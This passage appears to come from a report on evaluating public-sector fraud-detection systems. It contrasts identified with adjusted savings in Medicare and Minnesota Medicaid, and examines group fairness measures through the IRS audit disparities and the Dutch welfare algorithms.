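To weigh the harm from wrong flags, an agency needs a believable estimate of the benefit from correct ones. Agencies and vendors usually announce identified savings, the value of everything a system flagged or acted on. Much of that money never comes back, and the agency would have kept some of it without the system.

### From dollars flagged to dollars saved

Suppose a new system costs $3 million to run and flags $100 million of claims that an agency has already paid.

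| Step | Amount left |
|---|---|
| **Flagged** | $100 million |
| **Confirmed by reviewers** | $40 million |
| **Still owed after appeals** | $32 million |
| **Collected** | $12 million |
| **Collected only because of the system** | $8 million |
| **After program costs of $3 million** | $5 million |
| **After costs to honest claimants of $2 million** | $3 million |

Adjusted savings are an estimate of the $12 million. The agency could divide any of the first five amounts by its $3 million and advertise a return of $2.70 to $33 per dollar.

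The main attraction of prepayment review is that an agency that refuses a claim has no money to recover. But refusing or delaying a payment doesn't always save money. If a clinic adds a missing signature, resubmits the claim and gets paid, a report that counts the first refusal overstates the savings by the full amount of the claim. The agency also saves nothing if it holds a payment for a month and then releases it.

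### Medicare's Fraud Prevention System

The Small Business Jobs Act of 2010 required HHS, the federal health department, to use predictive models to catch improper Medicare claims, and Congress provided $100 million. CMS started the Fraud Prevention System in June 2011. The software looks for unusual billing and sends leads to private contractors, who also work from patients' complaints and their own data analysis. After an investigation, CMS can suspend a provider's payments, revoke its right to bill Medicare, block some of its claims or demand money back. The contractors can also refer the case to law enforcement.

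The law required the department's inspector general to certify the savings for each of the first three years. CMS (2012) reported that the first year's leads had produced 536 new fraud investigations, but the inspector general couldn't verify the savings. CMS then used past cases to calculate an adjustment factor for each type of action, which is the share of the identified money that it could expect to collect or avoid paying.

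The adjustment greatly changed the results, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Its Processes* (2019).

| | Second year (to September 2013) | Third year (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| **Identified savings** | $210.7 million | $454.0 million |
| **Identified savings per dollar spent** | $5.2 | $9.7 |
| **Adjusted savings** | $54.2 million | $133.2 million |
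| **Adjusted savings per dollar spent** | $1.3 | $2.8 |

*The Fraud Prevention System Increased Recovery and Prevention of Improper Medicare Payments* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2015) breaks down the system's third-year results by type of action.

| Action | Identified | Adjusted | Share expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Referrals to law enforcement** | $142.3 million | $8.4 million | 6% |
| **Revoked billing rights** | $135.6 million | $75.2 million | 55% |
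| **Overpayment demands** | $134.8 million | $20.8 million | 15% |
| **Claims held for review** | $24.0 million | $14.2 million | 59% |
| **Suspended payments** | $9.8 million | $9.5 million | 96% |
| **Automatic denials and rejections** | $7.5 million | $5.1 million | 69% |

CMS did far better at stopping payments than at recovering money already paid. Over the two years, it identified $385.9 million in savings from overpayment demands and referrals, of which it expected to recover $39.2 million, or about 10 percent.

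### Why so little money came back

The inspector general found that overpayment demands often reached the collectors too late. By then, some providers had stopped billing Medicare, so the collectors couldn't deduct the debt from future payments. Others had little money, had closed or had disappeared. In one case, a contractor referred a $1.8 million overpayment for collection in November 2014. By December, the provider was no longer receiving Medicare payments, and the collectors recovered nothing.

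Appeals reduced the total further. One provider persuaded an appeals body to cut a $5.5 million demand by $3.8 million and agreed to repay the remaining $1.7 million over several years. CMS had already counted the full amount in both cases.

CMS also had no standard method for valuing referrals to law enforcement. In a limited earlier review, one contractor had found that 65 percent of a provider's claims for office visits and similar services were improper. It applied that rate to about $970,000 of payments over three years and reported $630,000 in identified savings. Law enforcement declined the case, and when the contractor looked more closely, it found overpayments of about $4,000.

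Some referrals involved criminals who had set up false storefronts and moved the money offshore. A prosecutor also needs stronger evidence than an agency does, so a case can fail in court even if the payments were improper.

It was also difficult to decide which savings to credit to the system. The inspector general accepted $454 million of the $586 million that contractors reported for the third year. In one rejected case, a contractor was already acting against a provider when an analyst noticed a lead from the system and added it to the file. The contractor then credited the system with $981,000.

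The inspector general gave the system full credit when a lead helped an existing investigation, because the office couldn't divide the credit. In one case, the system identified two more suspicious providers, and the inspector general credited it with the whole $16 million. If you count only the savings that the inspector general classed as initiated by the system, the third-year return falls from $2.8 to $1.8 per dollar.

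Even the adjusted figures are partly guesses. Revoked billing rights account for 56 percent of the third year's adjusted savings, which CMS estimated from the bills it thinks those providers would otherwise have sent. If CMS estimated twice the true amount, the return would be $2.0. CMS also didn't compare the system with any similar technology that year, saying comparable programs were hard to identify. So nobody knows how many of these providers the contractors would have caught through complaints and their own analysis.

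### Which figure should guide expansion?

In 2015 CMS told the inspector general that it would keep making decisions about expanding the system "based primarily on the identified savings". It argued that the system was a tool for prevention, and that recovering money depended on many other processes. It also cited benefits that are hard to measure, such as closer cooperation with law enforcement and a "sentinel effect", in which providers behave better because they know they are being watched. The inspector general replied that identified savings don't represent a true return, because CMS recovers or avoids paying only part of that money, and that adjusted savings should guide expansion.

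CMS has a point if the question is how well the software detects bad claims. The $1.8 million lead wasn't wrong just because the collectors got it late. But identified savings are a poor measure of detection too, as the $630,000 referral shows. If CMS expanded the system without fixing collection, each extra dollar identified in overpayments and referrals would probably bring in about ten cents.

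The sentinel effect may be real, but identified savings don't measure it. There is no reason to think the $346.7 million CMS didn't expect to recover equals the amount other providers were deterred from billing. The inspector general had the better argument about expansion, and CMS should have estimated deterrence separately.

CMS nevertheless stopped publishing adjusted savings for a while. It reported $654.8 million of identified savings for 2015, and returns of $11 per dollar for fiscal 2015 and $6.3 for fiscal 2016. In fiscal 2016, 76 percent of the identified savings came from overpayment demands and referrals. Applying the third year's average adjustment factors, about 59 percent for prevention and 10.5 percent for recoveries, would reduce that year's return to roughly $1.4 per dollar. This may slightly understate the system's return, since the costs included building its replacement,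 which had not yet saved anything.

CMS went back to adjusted savings in its report for fiscal 2017, and the HHS Office of Inspector General marked its recommendations as implemented in August 2020. But CMS now combines most of the system's savings with those of its contractors, so outsiders can't calculate the system's own return. A 2017 audit by the same office had found that CMS couldn't trace savings to individual models, so it couldn't tell which models were worth keeping. CMS planned to fix this in the new version of the system.

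### Optum's figures for Minnesota

Optum's 2026 reports on Minnesota's 14 high-risk Medicaid services contain five dollar figures that readers could mistake for savings.

| Optum's term | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| **Potential savings** | $1.7 billion, later about $1.0 billion | Past payments that clearer rules might have stopped |
| **Direct recoveries** | $52.3 million | Past payments that seem to break a written rule |
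| **Provider findings** | $21.4 million | Past payments to 19 providers that Optum suggested reviewing |
| **Prepayment findings** | $2.9 million | Unpaid claims flagged in the first two runs |
| **Cost avoidance** | $165 million | Fall in spending from the third to the fourth quarter of 2025 |

The first four amounts are flags, so they belong in the top row of the table of steps. Optum's *Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) warns that the state can't count on recovering the first two in full. MinneapoliMedia's *Minnesota Confronts Its Medicaid Blind Spots* nevertheless described the largest as "estimated losses".

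Optum's analysts looked for claims that the state's software would probably have denied or reduced under better policies. The state can't recover most of these "potential savings", because no clear rule forbade the payments. Stricter policies could reduce future spending, but that would be a real saving only if patients didn't need the care.

The original total also seems to have counted some money more than once. Optum attributed $1.05 billion of it to autism services, but Alpha News reported that the state paid only about $743 million for them in the whole period. Optum's table includes the note "Counts may be duplicated", so Optum may have counted a claim more than once if several of its tests flagged it. The later addendum reduced the autism figure to $703 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Third-party’ auditor investigating Minnesota fraud received millions in state Medicaid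 funds*.

That is still about 95 percent of the state's spending on the service, and state officials said that Optum had flagged over 90 percent of autism claims. Flagging nearly every claim doesn't help reviewers choose which ones to read. If the flags cover 95 percent of the money, their precision can be at most about 6 percent better than a random selection's. The result may reflect the state's autism policy, but it is of little use for identifying dishonest providers. Connolly told reporters that some flagged claims might deserve approval and some providers might need training, Minnesota Reformer reported.

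The $52.3 million is more reliable. Transport accounts for $24.0 million of it, overnight supervision for $11.5 million and autism services for $8.6 million. If Minnesota recovered the same share as Medicare did on its overpayment demands, about 15 percent, it would get back roughly $8 million. The state may recover more, because it can deduct debts from future payments to providers that are still in business, but it may recover less, because Medicare's contractors had investigated their cases and Optum's had only been flagged.

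### The first prepayment runs

Optum delivered its first prepayment flags on December 31, 2025, and its second set on January 15. The state's software had already assigned a status to each flagged claim.

| | December run | January run |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged lines** | 6,453 | 12,281 |
| **Value of flagged lines** | $231,426 | $2,672,017 |
| **Of which already suspended** | $75,499 | $2,465,439 |
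| **Of which about to be paid** | $155,928 | $206,578 |

Optum lists a value of zero for the December lines that the state was already going to deny. Only about $363,000 of the $2.9 million, or 12 percent, was going to be paid to providers. The reports don't explain the code on the suspended January claims. If the state had suspended them for its own reasons, Optum's flags added little. If the code marks a general hold that the state placed on high-risk services so that Optum could check them, the hold was part of the same program but doesn't show that the claims were bad.

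Even at $1,000 each, the 70 or so claims that state reviewers denied in the first cycle would total only about $70,000, and some providers may have corrected their claims and had them approved the second time.

The review also delayed payments to all providers. According to Connolly (2026), in *House Human Services Committee Hearing*, the state used to pay every two weeks for claims from the previous two weeks, and it now pays for claims from the two weeks before that. He called this a one-time delay for existing providers. The schedule shifted only once, but providers now wait two weeks longer for every payment.

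Spending on the 14 services averaged roughly $600 million a quarter, so two weeks' spending is about $94 million. If providers borrowed that much at 8 percent a year, they would pay about $7.5 million a year in interest. The state earns some interest on the money in the meantime, so the net cost to the public is lower. To cover the full $7.5 million, the review would have to prevent about $290,000 of wrong payments in each of the year's 26 cycles.

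### Did Minnesota avoid $165 million?

Optum's prepayment flags can't have caused the $165 million fall in spending from the third to the fourth quarter of 2025, because the first flags arrived on the last day of the fourth quarter. But Optum counted the whole fall as cost avoidance and wrote that "inappropriate billing declined" between the two quarters. FOX 9's *DHS Audit* described the $165 million as money the state had saved by denying claims.

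The $165 million would need to pass the same steps as any other claimed saving:

1. **Confirmed.** Optum didn't check whether the missing bills would have been improper. It measured a drop in total payments.
2. **Not paid.** The state delayed payments in December and January. If the whole two-week delay fell in December, it would account for about $94 million of the drop without the state refusing a single claim. Providers also have 12 months to submit some claims, so recent totals can be too low for a while.
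3. **Net of costs.** The figure leaves out the cost of the review, the providers' borrowing and any care that patients lost.
4. **Compared with what would have happened anyway.** Over the same months, Minnesota was investigating providers and had closed its housing stabilization program. Optum itself credits national attention and the state's stronger oversight, so even a real saving would not be a result of its software.

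Some of the fall is probably genuine. Dishonest companies had good reason to stop billing when the state and federal governments were both looking at them. To find out how much of the fall is genuine, the state could compare high-risk services with its other Medicaid services, by date of service rather than date of payment, once the deadline for late claims has passed. For services at the end of 2025, it could do this in January 2027.

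Some savings to one government are costs to another. When CMS disallowed $112 million in November 2026, for example, the cost shifted from federal taxpayers to Minnesota taxpayers.

### How to find out what would have happened anyway

A random holdout is the clearest way to check reported savings. Suppose an insurer pays 2,000 clinics and randomly chooses 200 to handle with its old checks only. After a few months, it pays the clinics under the new system an average of $96,000 a month and the holdout clinics $100,000. The system is saving about $4,000 a month per clinic, or $7.2 million a month across the 1,800 clinics under it.

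The system's own records might show $12 million in refused claims for the same month. The extra $4.8 million would be claims that the old checks would also have stopped, or that clinics later corrected and were paid for.

Clinics vary in size, so simply comparing their payments gives an imprecise estimate of the saving. If monthly payments have a standard deviation of $50,000, the 95 percent interval for the saving runs from about −$3,300 to $11,300 per clinic, which includes zero. The insurer can get a much more precise estimate by comparing how much each clinic's payments changed since the previous year. If those changes have a standard deviation of $10,000, the interval narrows to between about $2,500 and $5,500 per clinic, or $4.6 million to $9.8 million a month in total.

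The insurer should assign whole clinics to the holdout, not individual claims, because a clinic that has one claim refused may change how it bills the rest. In this example, the holdout costs about $800,000 a month in wrong payments that the new system would have stopped. The insurer should also keep the list of holdout clinics secret, or dishonest clinics could send their claims through them. But if clinics don't know which group they are in, the new system may deter all of them from billing wrongly, and that part of the savings won't show up in the comparison.

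A staggered rollout can measure more of the deterrence. The agency introduces the system in one region at a time, in random order, and compares each region with those still waiting. Everyone in a region knows when the checks start, so the comparison includes their reaction. An agency with few regions will get an imprecise answer. Minnesota started its review of all 14 services at about the same time, so it had no comparison group among them. It would have had one if it had started with seven services chosen at random.

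An agency that has already launched a system everywhere can sometimes estimate savings by comparing cases just above and below its cutoff. Suppose it reviews every provider with a risk score of 70 or more. Providers that score 69 and 71 are nearly alike, but the agency reviews only those that score 71. If payments over the next year average $95,000 just below the cutoff and $88,000 just above it, the review probably saved about $7,000 per provider. This estimate applies only to providers near the cutoff, and savings may be larger for the riskiest ones. The comparison fails if providers can adjust their scores, or if reviewers also examine many cases below the cutoff.

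### Shi's study of Medicare audits

Maggie Shi's *Monitoring for Waste* (2024) uses a similar idea. Medicare hired private firms, called recovery audit contractors, to look for unnecessary hospital stays after it had paid for them, and let the firms keep a share of what they reclaimed. Each firm covered its own region, and some audited far more than others. Shi compared hospitals close to each other on opposite sides of the regional borders, before and after the program expanded in 2011. These hospitals treat similar patients, so any difference that appeared after the expansion probably came from the audits.

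One study estimated that Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on monitoring. Most of the savings came from hospitals admitting fewer patients afterwards, not from money the auditors recovered.

Fewer admissions are a real saving only if patients didn't need them, so Shi also looked at patients' health. Medicare had introduced a rule that made auditors less likely to challenge stays lasting past two midnights. Patients who reached the emergency department just after midnight were therefore more likely to be audited than otherwise similar patients who arrived just before. Shi found no evidence that patients were harmed when hospitals stopped admitting them. The audits did raise hospitals' administrative costs, mostly at the start, including spending on software to check whether admissions were medically necessary.

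The study supports CMS's belief that audits change behavior, and it suggests that counting only recovered money can miss most of the benefit. But hospitals expect to bill Medicare for decades and can change their practices. A company that exists only to send false bills has less reason to worry about a repayment demand, since it may have closed by the time the demand arrives. Shi's return per dollar therefore shouldn't be applied to a system that mainly flags fraud.

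### Estimating prevention and deterrence

Agencies that have no comparison group often estimate savings by projecting past spending forward. The Healthcare Fraud Prevention Partnership, a group of government agencies and private insurers that CMS oversees, published such a method in 2024. According to GAO, the analyst picks an enforcement action and the type of spending it might affect, then chooses periods before and after the action. The analyst compares spending in the two periods and uses the earlier costs to estimate what spending would have been without enforcement. For one whistleblower lawsuit that recovered $275 million, the partnership estimated that deterrence saved a further $2.6 billion to $5.9 billion.

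The savings estimate depends heavily on the assumed trend. Suppose annual spending on a service rises from $100 million to $250 million over four years, a court convicts a large provider, and spending then falls to $120 million a year for the next four years.

| Assumed spending without the conviction | Estimated savings over four years |
|---|---|
| **Keeps rising by $50 million a year** | $1,020 million |
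| **Stays at $250 million** | $520 million |
| **Falls to $150 million on its own** | $120 million |

The partnership's approach allows for a cautious trend and a steeper one, which correspond to the first two rows. The third row matters too, because investigators tend to act after spending has jumped, and some jumps would have reversed anyway. Medicare might also have changed its rules or prices in the same year. Comparing spending with that on a similar service the case didn't affect would help show how much of the fall came from the conviction.

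Savings from prevented payments are easier to estimate when the payments are predictable. The inspector general of the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, a federal insurer of private pensions, compared the corporation's payment list with other records and found 56 people who had died. The corporation had paid them $1.1 million in error, and stopping the payments avoided another $479,000. A pension continues at a fixed rate until someone stops it, so projecting its future payments is far safer than projecting what a revoked Medicare provider would have billed.

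GAO's guide also reproduces a worked example from the International Public Sector Fraud Forum, in which an agency spends $250,000 over five years on training staff to prevent identity theft. The example shows a return of 1.77, but the agency itself saves only $164,250, or $0.66 per dollar spent. The other $276,795 goes to people who avoid identity theft. Counting their benefit is reasonable, but an agency that does so should also count the costs to honest people it wrongly flags. The whole calculation depends on the assumption that the training cuts the risk by 10 percentage points more each year.

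### When the savings figure becomes a target

GAO warns that staff may manipulate a fraud measure if their pay or budget depends on it, and that managers may favor investigations over prevention because closed cases and convictions are easy to count. It advises agencies to use several measures, judge their controls as a whole, involve staff at every level, and avoid tying pay or budgets to any one fraud measure.

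That last piece of advice is hard to follow, since the same guide recommends calculating returns to justify funding. An agency that asks for money based on one ratio has already tied its budget to that ratio. Publishing every step from dollars flagged to net savings would make manipulation harder, because inflating the first figure would make the later ones look worse by comparison.

GAO tells managers to measure outcomes rather than activity, but one of its own examples is an activity measure, a rise of more than 200 percent in Medicare referrals to law enforcement after agencies began meeting regularly. More referrals could mean better cooperation or more weak cases. CMS expected to recover about six cents on the dollar from the Fraud Prevention System's referrals.

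Medicare's WISeR contractors earn a share of the savings, but vendors that don't can also have an incentive to report large ones. Optum's contract with Minnesota runs for a year, and large figures make a renewal easier to defend. In a separate assessment, Optum (2026) presented a "value story" about how much more the state could save with stronger claims-editing software, which Optum sells. The estimate may be fair, but an agency should have someone with nothing to sell check the calculation. In the UK, public bodies report quarterly on the fraud they detect, prevent and recover, and the Public Sector Fraud Authority convenes an expert panel to check how they calculated the benefits.

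## Who bears the wrong flags?

A system can save more money than it costs and still put most of the harm from its wrong flags on one group. A single error rate for the whole program won't show this, so evaluators calculate each measure separately for groups such as women, older people or foreign nationals.

### Measuring each group

Suppose a benefits agency pays two groups, A and B, of 100,000 people each. Fraud is twice as common in group B as in group A, and most people in group B have no savings.

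| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Fraudulent claimants** | 1,000 (1%) | 2,000 (2%) |
| **True flags** | 800 | 1,600 |
| **False flags** | 1,867 | 3,733 |
| **Flag rate** | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| **Precision** | 30% | 30% |
| **Sensitivity** | 80% | 80% |
| **False positive rate** | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| **Cost of a wrong flag** | $150 | $800 |
| **Total cost to honest claimants** | $0.3 million | $3.0 million |

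The flag rate is the share of all members of a group who face a check. The false positive rate is the chance that an honest member is flagged. Comparing precision across groups shows whether a flag is equally likely to be correct in each. Sensitivity is the share of a group's fraud that the system catches, and the fraud it misses matters most when the victims belong to the same group, as when a clinic bills for care that its poorer patients never received.

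The costs per wrong flag come from the earlier example of a delayed $2,000 payment, where the higher figure included lost pay and a late rent fee. A household with savings can pay its rent during the delay. Honest people in group B are twice as likely to be flagged and lose over five times as much each time, so wrong flags cost them an average of about $30 each, compared with $3 in group A. Even if the agency equalized every error rate, group B would still lose over five times as much per wrong flag.

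### Small groups and missing records

True cases are rare, so a small group contains very few of them. Here is group A next to a group of 1,000 people with the same error rates. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, assuming reviewers checked everyone.

| | 100,000 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| **False positive rate of 1.9%** | 1.8% to 2.0% | 1.2% to 3.0% |
| **Precision of 30%** | 28% to 32% | 16% to 48% |
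| **Sensitivity of 80%** | 77% to 82% | 49% to 94% |

The smaller group has only 10 fraudulent members, so the evaluator can learn very little about sensitivity in that group. An agency can combine several years of data, or audit a larger share of small groups and weight the results. It also needs to allow for the number of comparisons, because if it tests 20 groups at the usual 95 percent level, about one will look different by chance.

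Agencies often don't know which demographic groups people belong to. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, asks claimants optional questions about characteristics such as ethnicity and disability. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of a fraud model, analyzed a characteristic only if at least 70 percent of people had answered the question about it. Too few of the people the model flagged had answered, so age was the only legally protected characteristic the department could test.

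The 70 percent rule protects against misleading results, since people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer. But it also lets a model run for years without anyone knowing how it treats people of different races. An agency could instead survey a random sample of a few thousand flagged and unflagged people, match its records to another agency's, or estimate race from names and addresses, as researchers did for US tax audits.

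### Why the measures can't all be equal

In the example, precision and sensitivity are the same in both groups, but the false positive rate is twice as high in group B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why this has to happen. Let p be a group's base rate. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives the identity

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × sensitivity

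The identity follows from counting people:

1. In a group of N people, p × N are fraudulent, and the system flags p × N × sensitivity of them.
2. At a precision of 30 percent, each true flag comes with 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33 false ones. Multiplying the true flags by this number gives the false flags.
3. Dividing the false flags by the (1 − p) × N honest people gives the false positive rate.

With precision at 30 percent and sensitivity at 80 percent, a base rate of 1 percent gives a false positive rate of 0.0101 × 2.33 × 0.8, or 1.9 percent. A base rate of 2 percent gives 0.0204 × 2.33 × 0.8, or 3.8 percent. When fraud is rare, p ÷ (1 − p) is almost the same as the base rate p, so doubling the base rate roughly doubles the false positive rate.

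Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In her data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants had reoffended. If the tool had equal precision and equal sensitivity for both groups, its false positive rate would be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

The identity rules out equal false positive rates, but a better system can still shrink the gap. If precision rose from 30 to 60 percent in both groups, the false positive rate would fall from 1.9 to 0.5 percent in group A and from 3.8 to 1.1 percent in group B. An honest person in group B would still be twice as likely to be flagged as an honest person in group A.

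### Which measure should an agency equalize?

One view is that a flag or a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) defends this view with the example of a tool that predicts whether people are tall from the length of their stride. More men than women are tall, so the tool wrongly labels a larger share of men who aren't tall than of women who aren't tall, even if each score is equally reliable for both sexes. The unequal false positive rates come from the difference in height and don't mean that a given score is more likely to be wrong for a man.

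People who want equal false positive rates argue from the honest claimant's point of view. In the benefits example, an honest member of group B is twice as likely to be flagged because other members of the group committed fraud. It doesn't help her that group B's flags are as accurate on average as group A's.

A lower false positive rate doesn't always mean a group is better off. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that the rate can fall when a tool's predictions about a group get worse, or when the group gains low-risk members. If group B's agency signed up another 98,000 honest people whom the system never flagged, the group's false positive rate would halve, but the same 3,733 honest people would still be flagged.

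Equalizing false positive rates can also mean flagging more honest people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent. At the same cutoff, their false positive rates are 26.7 and 9.3 percent. Lowering the cutoff for the second group raises its false positive rate to 26.9 percent, nearly equal to the first group's. The first group gains nothing, and the precision of the second group's flags falls from 68.5 to about 54 percent.

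For benefits, the argument for equal false positive rates is strongest when a flag itself causes harm, such as a stopped payment. If a flag only leads someone to read the file, precision matters more, because it determines whether the agency is wasting its reviewers' time on one group. The threshold rule protects people better than forcing the rates to match. A wrong flag does more harm to people without savings, so the agency should need stronger evidence before it stops their payments. It could base the higher threshold on savings or income, which it often knows, whereas using a different cutoff for each race or nationality could be illegal.

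### When the recorded base rate is wrong

All of this assumes that the agency knows each group's base rate. It usually knows only how much fraud its inspectors found, which depends on where they looked. Suppose two districts each have 100,000 claimants, of whom 1 percent are fraudulent. Inspectors check a random 20 percent in the east and find 200 frauds, and a random 10 percent in the west and find 100. A model that treats unchecked people as honest will learn that the east is twice as risky. If the agency then sends more inspectors there, its records will seem to confirm this.

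Precision can reveal the mistake. If the agency flags more people in the east than the true risk justifies, a smaller share of the eastern flags should turn out to be correct. This test fails if reviewers expect fraud in the east and are quicker to call a borderline case fraudulent there. Random audits in both districts, by reviewers who don't know why each case was chosen, are more reliable.

### Race and US tax audits

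Random audits made it possible to study whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more than others, and why. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS had selected about 780,000 for ordinary audits. It also used nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014.

The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighborhood. The method works like the odds calculation for flags. About 12 percent of Americans are Black, so the starting odds are 0.14 to 1. If a taxpayer's surname is three times as common among Black people as among others, the first name is twice as common, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in the neighborhood, the odds rise 24-fold to 3.3 to 1, or a probability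 of 77 percent. The calculation assumes that the three clues are independent within each race, which is probably false.

To check the estimates, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records from North Carolina, where voters had reported their own race. The estimated probabilities were generally close to the true shares, though they may have been too low for people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers.

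The researchers didn't assign each person to the likelier race. They calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways:

- **Probabilistic.** A return with a 77 percent probability counts as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer's return and 0.23 of someone else's. This mixes the groups, so it understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability.
- **Linear.** The researchers fitted a straight line to audit rates against the probabilities and compared its two ends. This overstates the gap if, within each race, the IRS more often audits people with higher estimated probabilities, for example because they tend to be poorer.

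The North Carolina data showed both patterns, so the true gap should lie between the two results. The researchers estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. This implies the IRS audited roughly 1.2 to 1.7 percent of Black taxpayers' returns and about 0.4 percent of everyone else's.

Some of the gap arises because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more often. But the gap was almost as large among EITC claimants alone, at 2.9 to 4.4 times, and much smaller among people who didn't claim the credit. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places* reports that Black taxpayers made 21 percent of EITC claims and received 43 percent of EITC audits.

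A higher audit rate for Black claimants could be reasonable if they underreported more tax. To check this, the researchers sorted EITC claimants into ten groups by how much tax they had underreported. The audit rate was higher for Black claimants in every group.

#### What the IRS was looking for

Most of the EITC audits came from an automated program that scores returns. The IRS has said publicly that the program's model targets overclaimed refundable credits, which are credits the government pays even to people who owe no tax. The model doesn't target total underreported tax. To test whether this choice mattered, Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to build selection models for each target.

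The model selected Black claimants at a higher rate than others when its target was overclaimed credits, but at a lower rate when its target was total underreported tax.

A model's target affects whom it flags. Suppose one taxpayer hides business income and underpays by $6,000, of which $1,500 is credit he shouldn't have received. Another claims a child who lived with a relative for most of the year and receives $3,000 too much. A model that looks for overclaimed credits ranks the second taxpayer higher, and one that looks for all unpaid tax ranks the first higher. Among claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), those who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black, while returns from Black claimants were more likely to break the rules about children.

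The target didn't explain the whole gap, which was larger than the differences in overclaimed credits would imply. The researchers suggest that the model's information about children, such as custody records, may predict less accurately for Black taxpayers. This evidence is weaker because the researchers couldn't disclose how the IRS's model works.

The IRS has reasons for its approach. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* reports that the EITC's improper payment rate rose from 24 percent in 2020 to 32 percent in 2022, and that an average EITC audit takes about five hours. Auditing business income takes longer. Elzayn and colleagues found that switching targets would detect more unpaid tax but raise the cost of each audit. They kept the number of audits the same, so their comparison doesn't show what the IRS would collect with the same budget.

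The audits are also hard on honest people. In 2014, the IRS did 94 percent of EITC audits by mail. About two-thirds began before the IRS had paid the refund, which it then held until the audit ended. If the taxpayer doesn't reply, the IRS generally refuses the credit. The average credit was $2,122 that year, and the largest was $6,143, so misunderstanding a letter can cost a family a large part of its income.

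The study led Democratic lawmakers and others to press the IRS for changes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Research From Jacob Goldin, Arun Ramesh, Colleagues Fuels Push*. In 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told senators that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it audited Black taxpayers at a higher rate. He then announced that the IRS would substantially cut mail audits of the EITC and some other refundable credits, and test changes to how it selects returns.

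Cutting the number of audits reduces the number of wrong ones, but if the selection rule stays the same, Black claimants will still receive about the same share of the audits that remain. To change that share, the IRS has to change what the model selects for or improve its information about children.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Rotterdam

In the best-known European case, the Dutch tax administration combined a biased system with extreme penalties and wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud in the 2010s. It often demanded a whole year's benefit back because parents couldn't document a small payment of their own, so debts could reach tens of thousands of euros. Its risk model included whether applicants had Dutch nationality as a factor, and the country's data protection authority later fined the administration €2.75 million over its use of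 nationality data. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and offered wronged parents at least €30,000 each.

Rotterdam used a model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Reporters from the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* obtained the model and reported in 2023 that it used 315 pieces of information, including caseworkers' subjective comments. The city could investigate the highest-scoring 10% of recipients. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised a person's score.

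According to van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, the burden fell mainly on migrant mothers in deprived areas. They argue that the city could have spotted this by examining the model's categories before using it. Checking women and migrants separately might have understated the problem for migrant mothers, but checking every combination of characteristics soon produces groups too small to measure.

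According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam told the reporters that it had never tested whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The reporters wrote that the city had already stopped using the model in 2021, but van Schie and colleagues date the decision to stop to 2023, after the investigation.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

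Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications and flagged some for investigation, a job that caseworkers had done before. An investigator could then ask a flagged applicant for bank statements or visit their home. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations, have a higher share of them end in a rejected application, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

The model used 15 pieces of information, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnic background. People could see how much each piece added to the score, and the model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The city trained it on past investigations, more than half of which were labeled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

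Lighthouse Reports obtained the first version's results by nationality. The last two rows of this table follow from the others.

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag rate** | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| **False discovery rate** | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| **Wrong flags as a share of all applicants** | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| **False positive rate** | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| **Base rate** | 47% | 60% |
| **Sensitivity** | 44% | 59% |

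The model treated applicants without Dutch nationality worse by most of these measures. But flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong, so by the standard of equal precision the model was biased against them. The base rates are far above the 7 percent that caseworkers flagged, so the test data, like the training data, probably contained a much higher share of suspicious applications than usual.

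The city chose to equalize wrong flags as a share of each group's applicants, because it wanted every group to bear the same burden of mistaken investigations. It considered the false discovery rate too narrow a measure, focused on efficiency. When true cases are rare, nearly all applicants are honest, so the city's choice is almost the same as equalizing false positive rates.

#### What the city corrected

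Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had investigators recheck the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly selected people without Dutch nationality 30 percent more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Caseworkers were also biased, but they wrongly investigated women more often than men, and people without Dutch nationality slightly less often than Dutch people.

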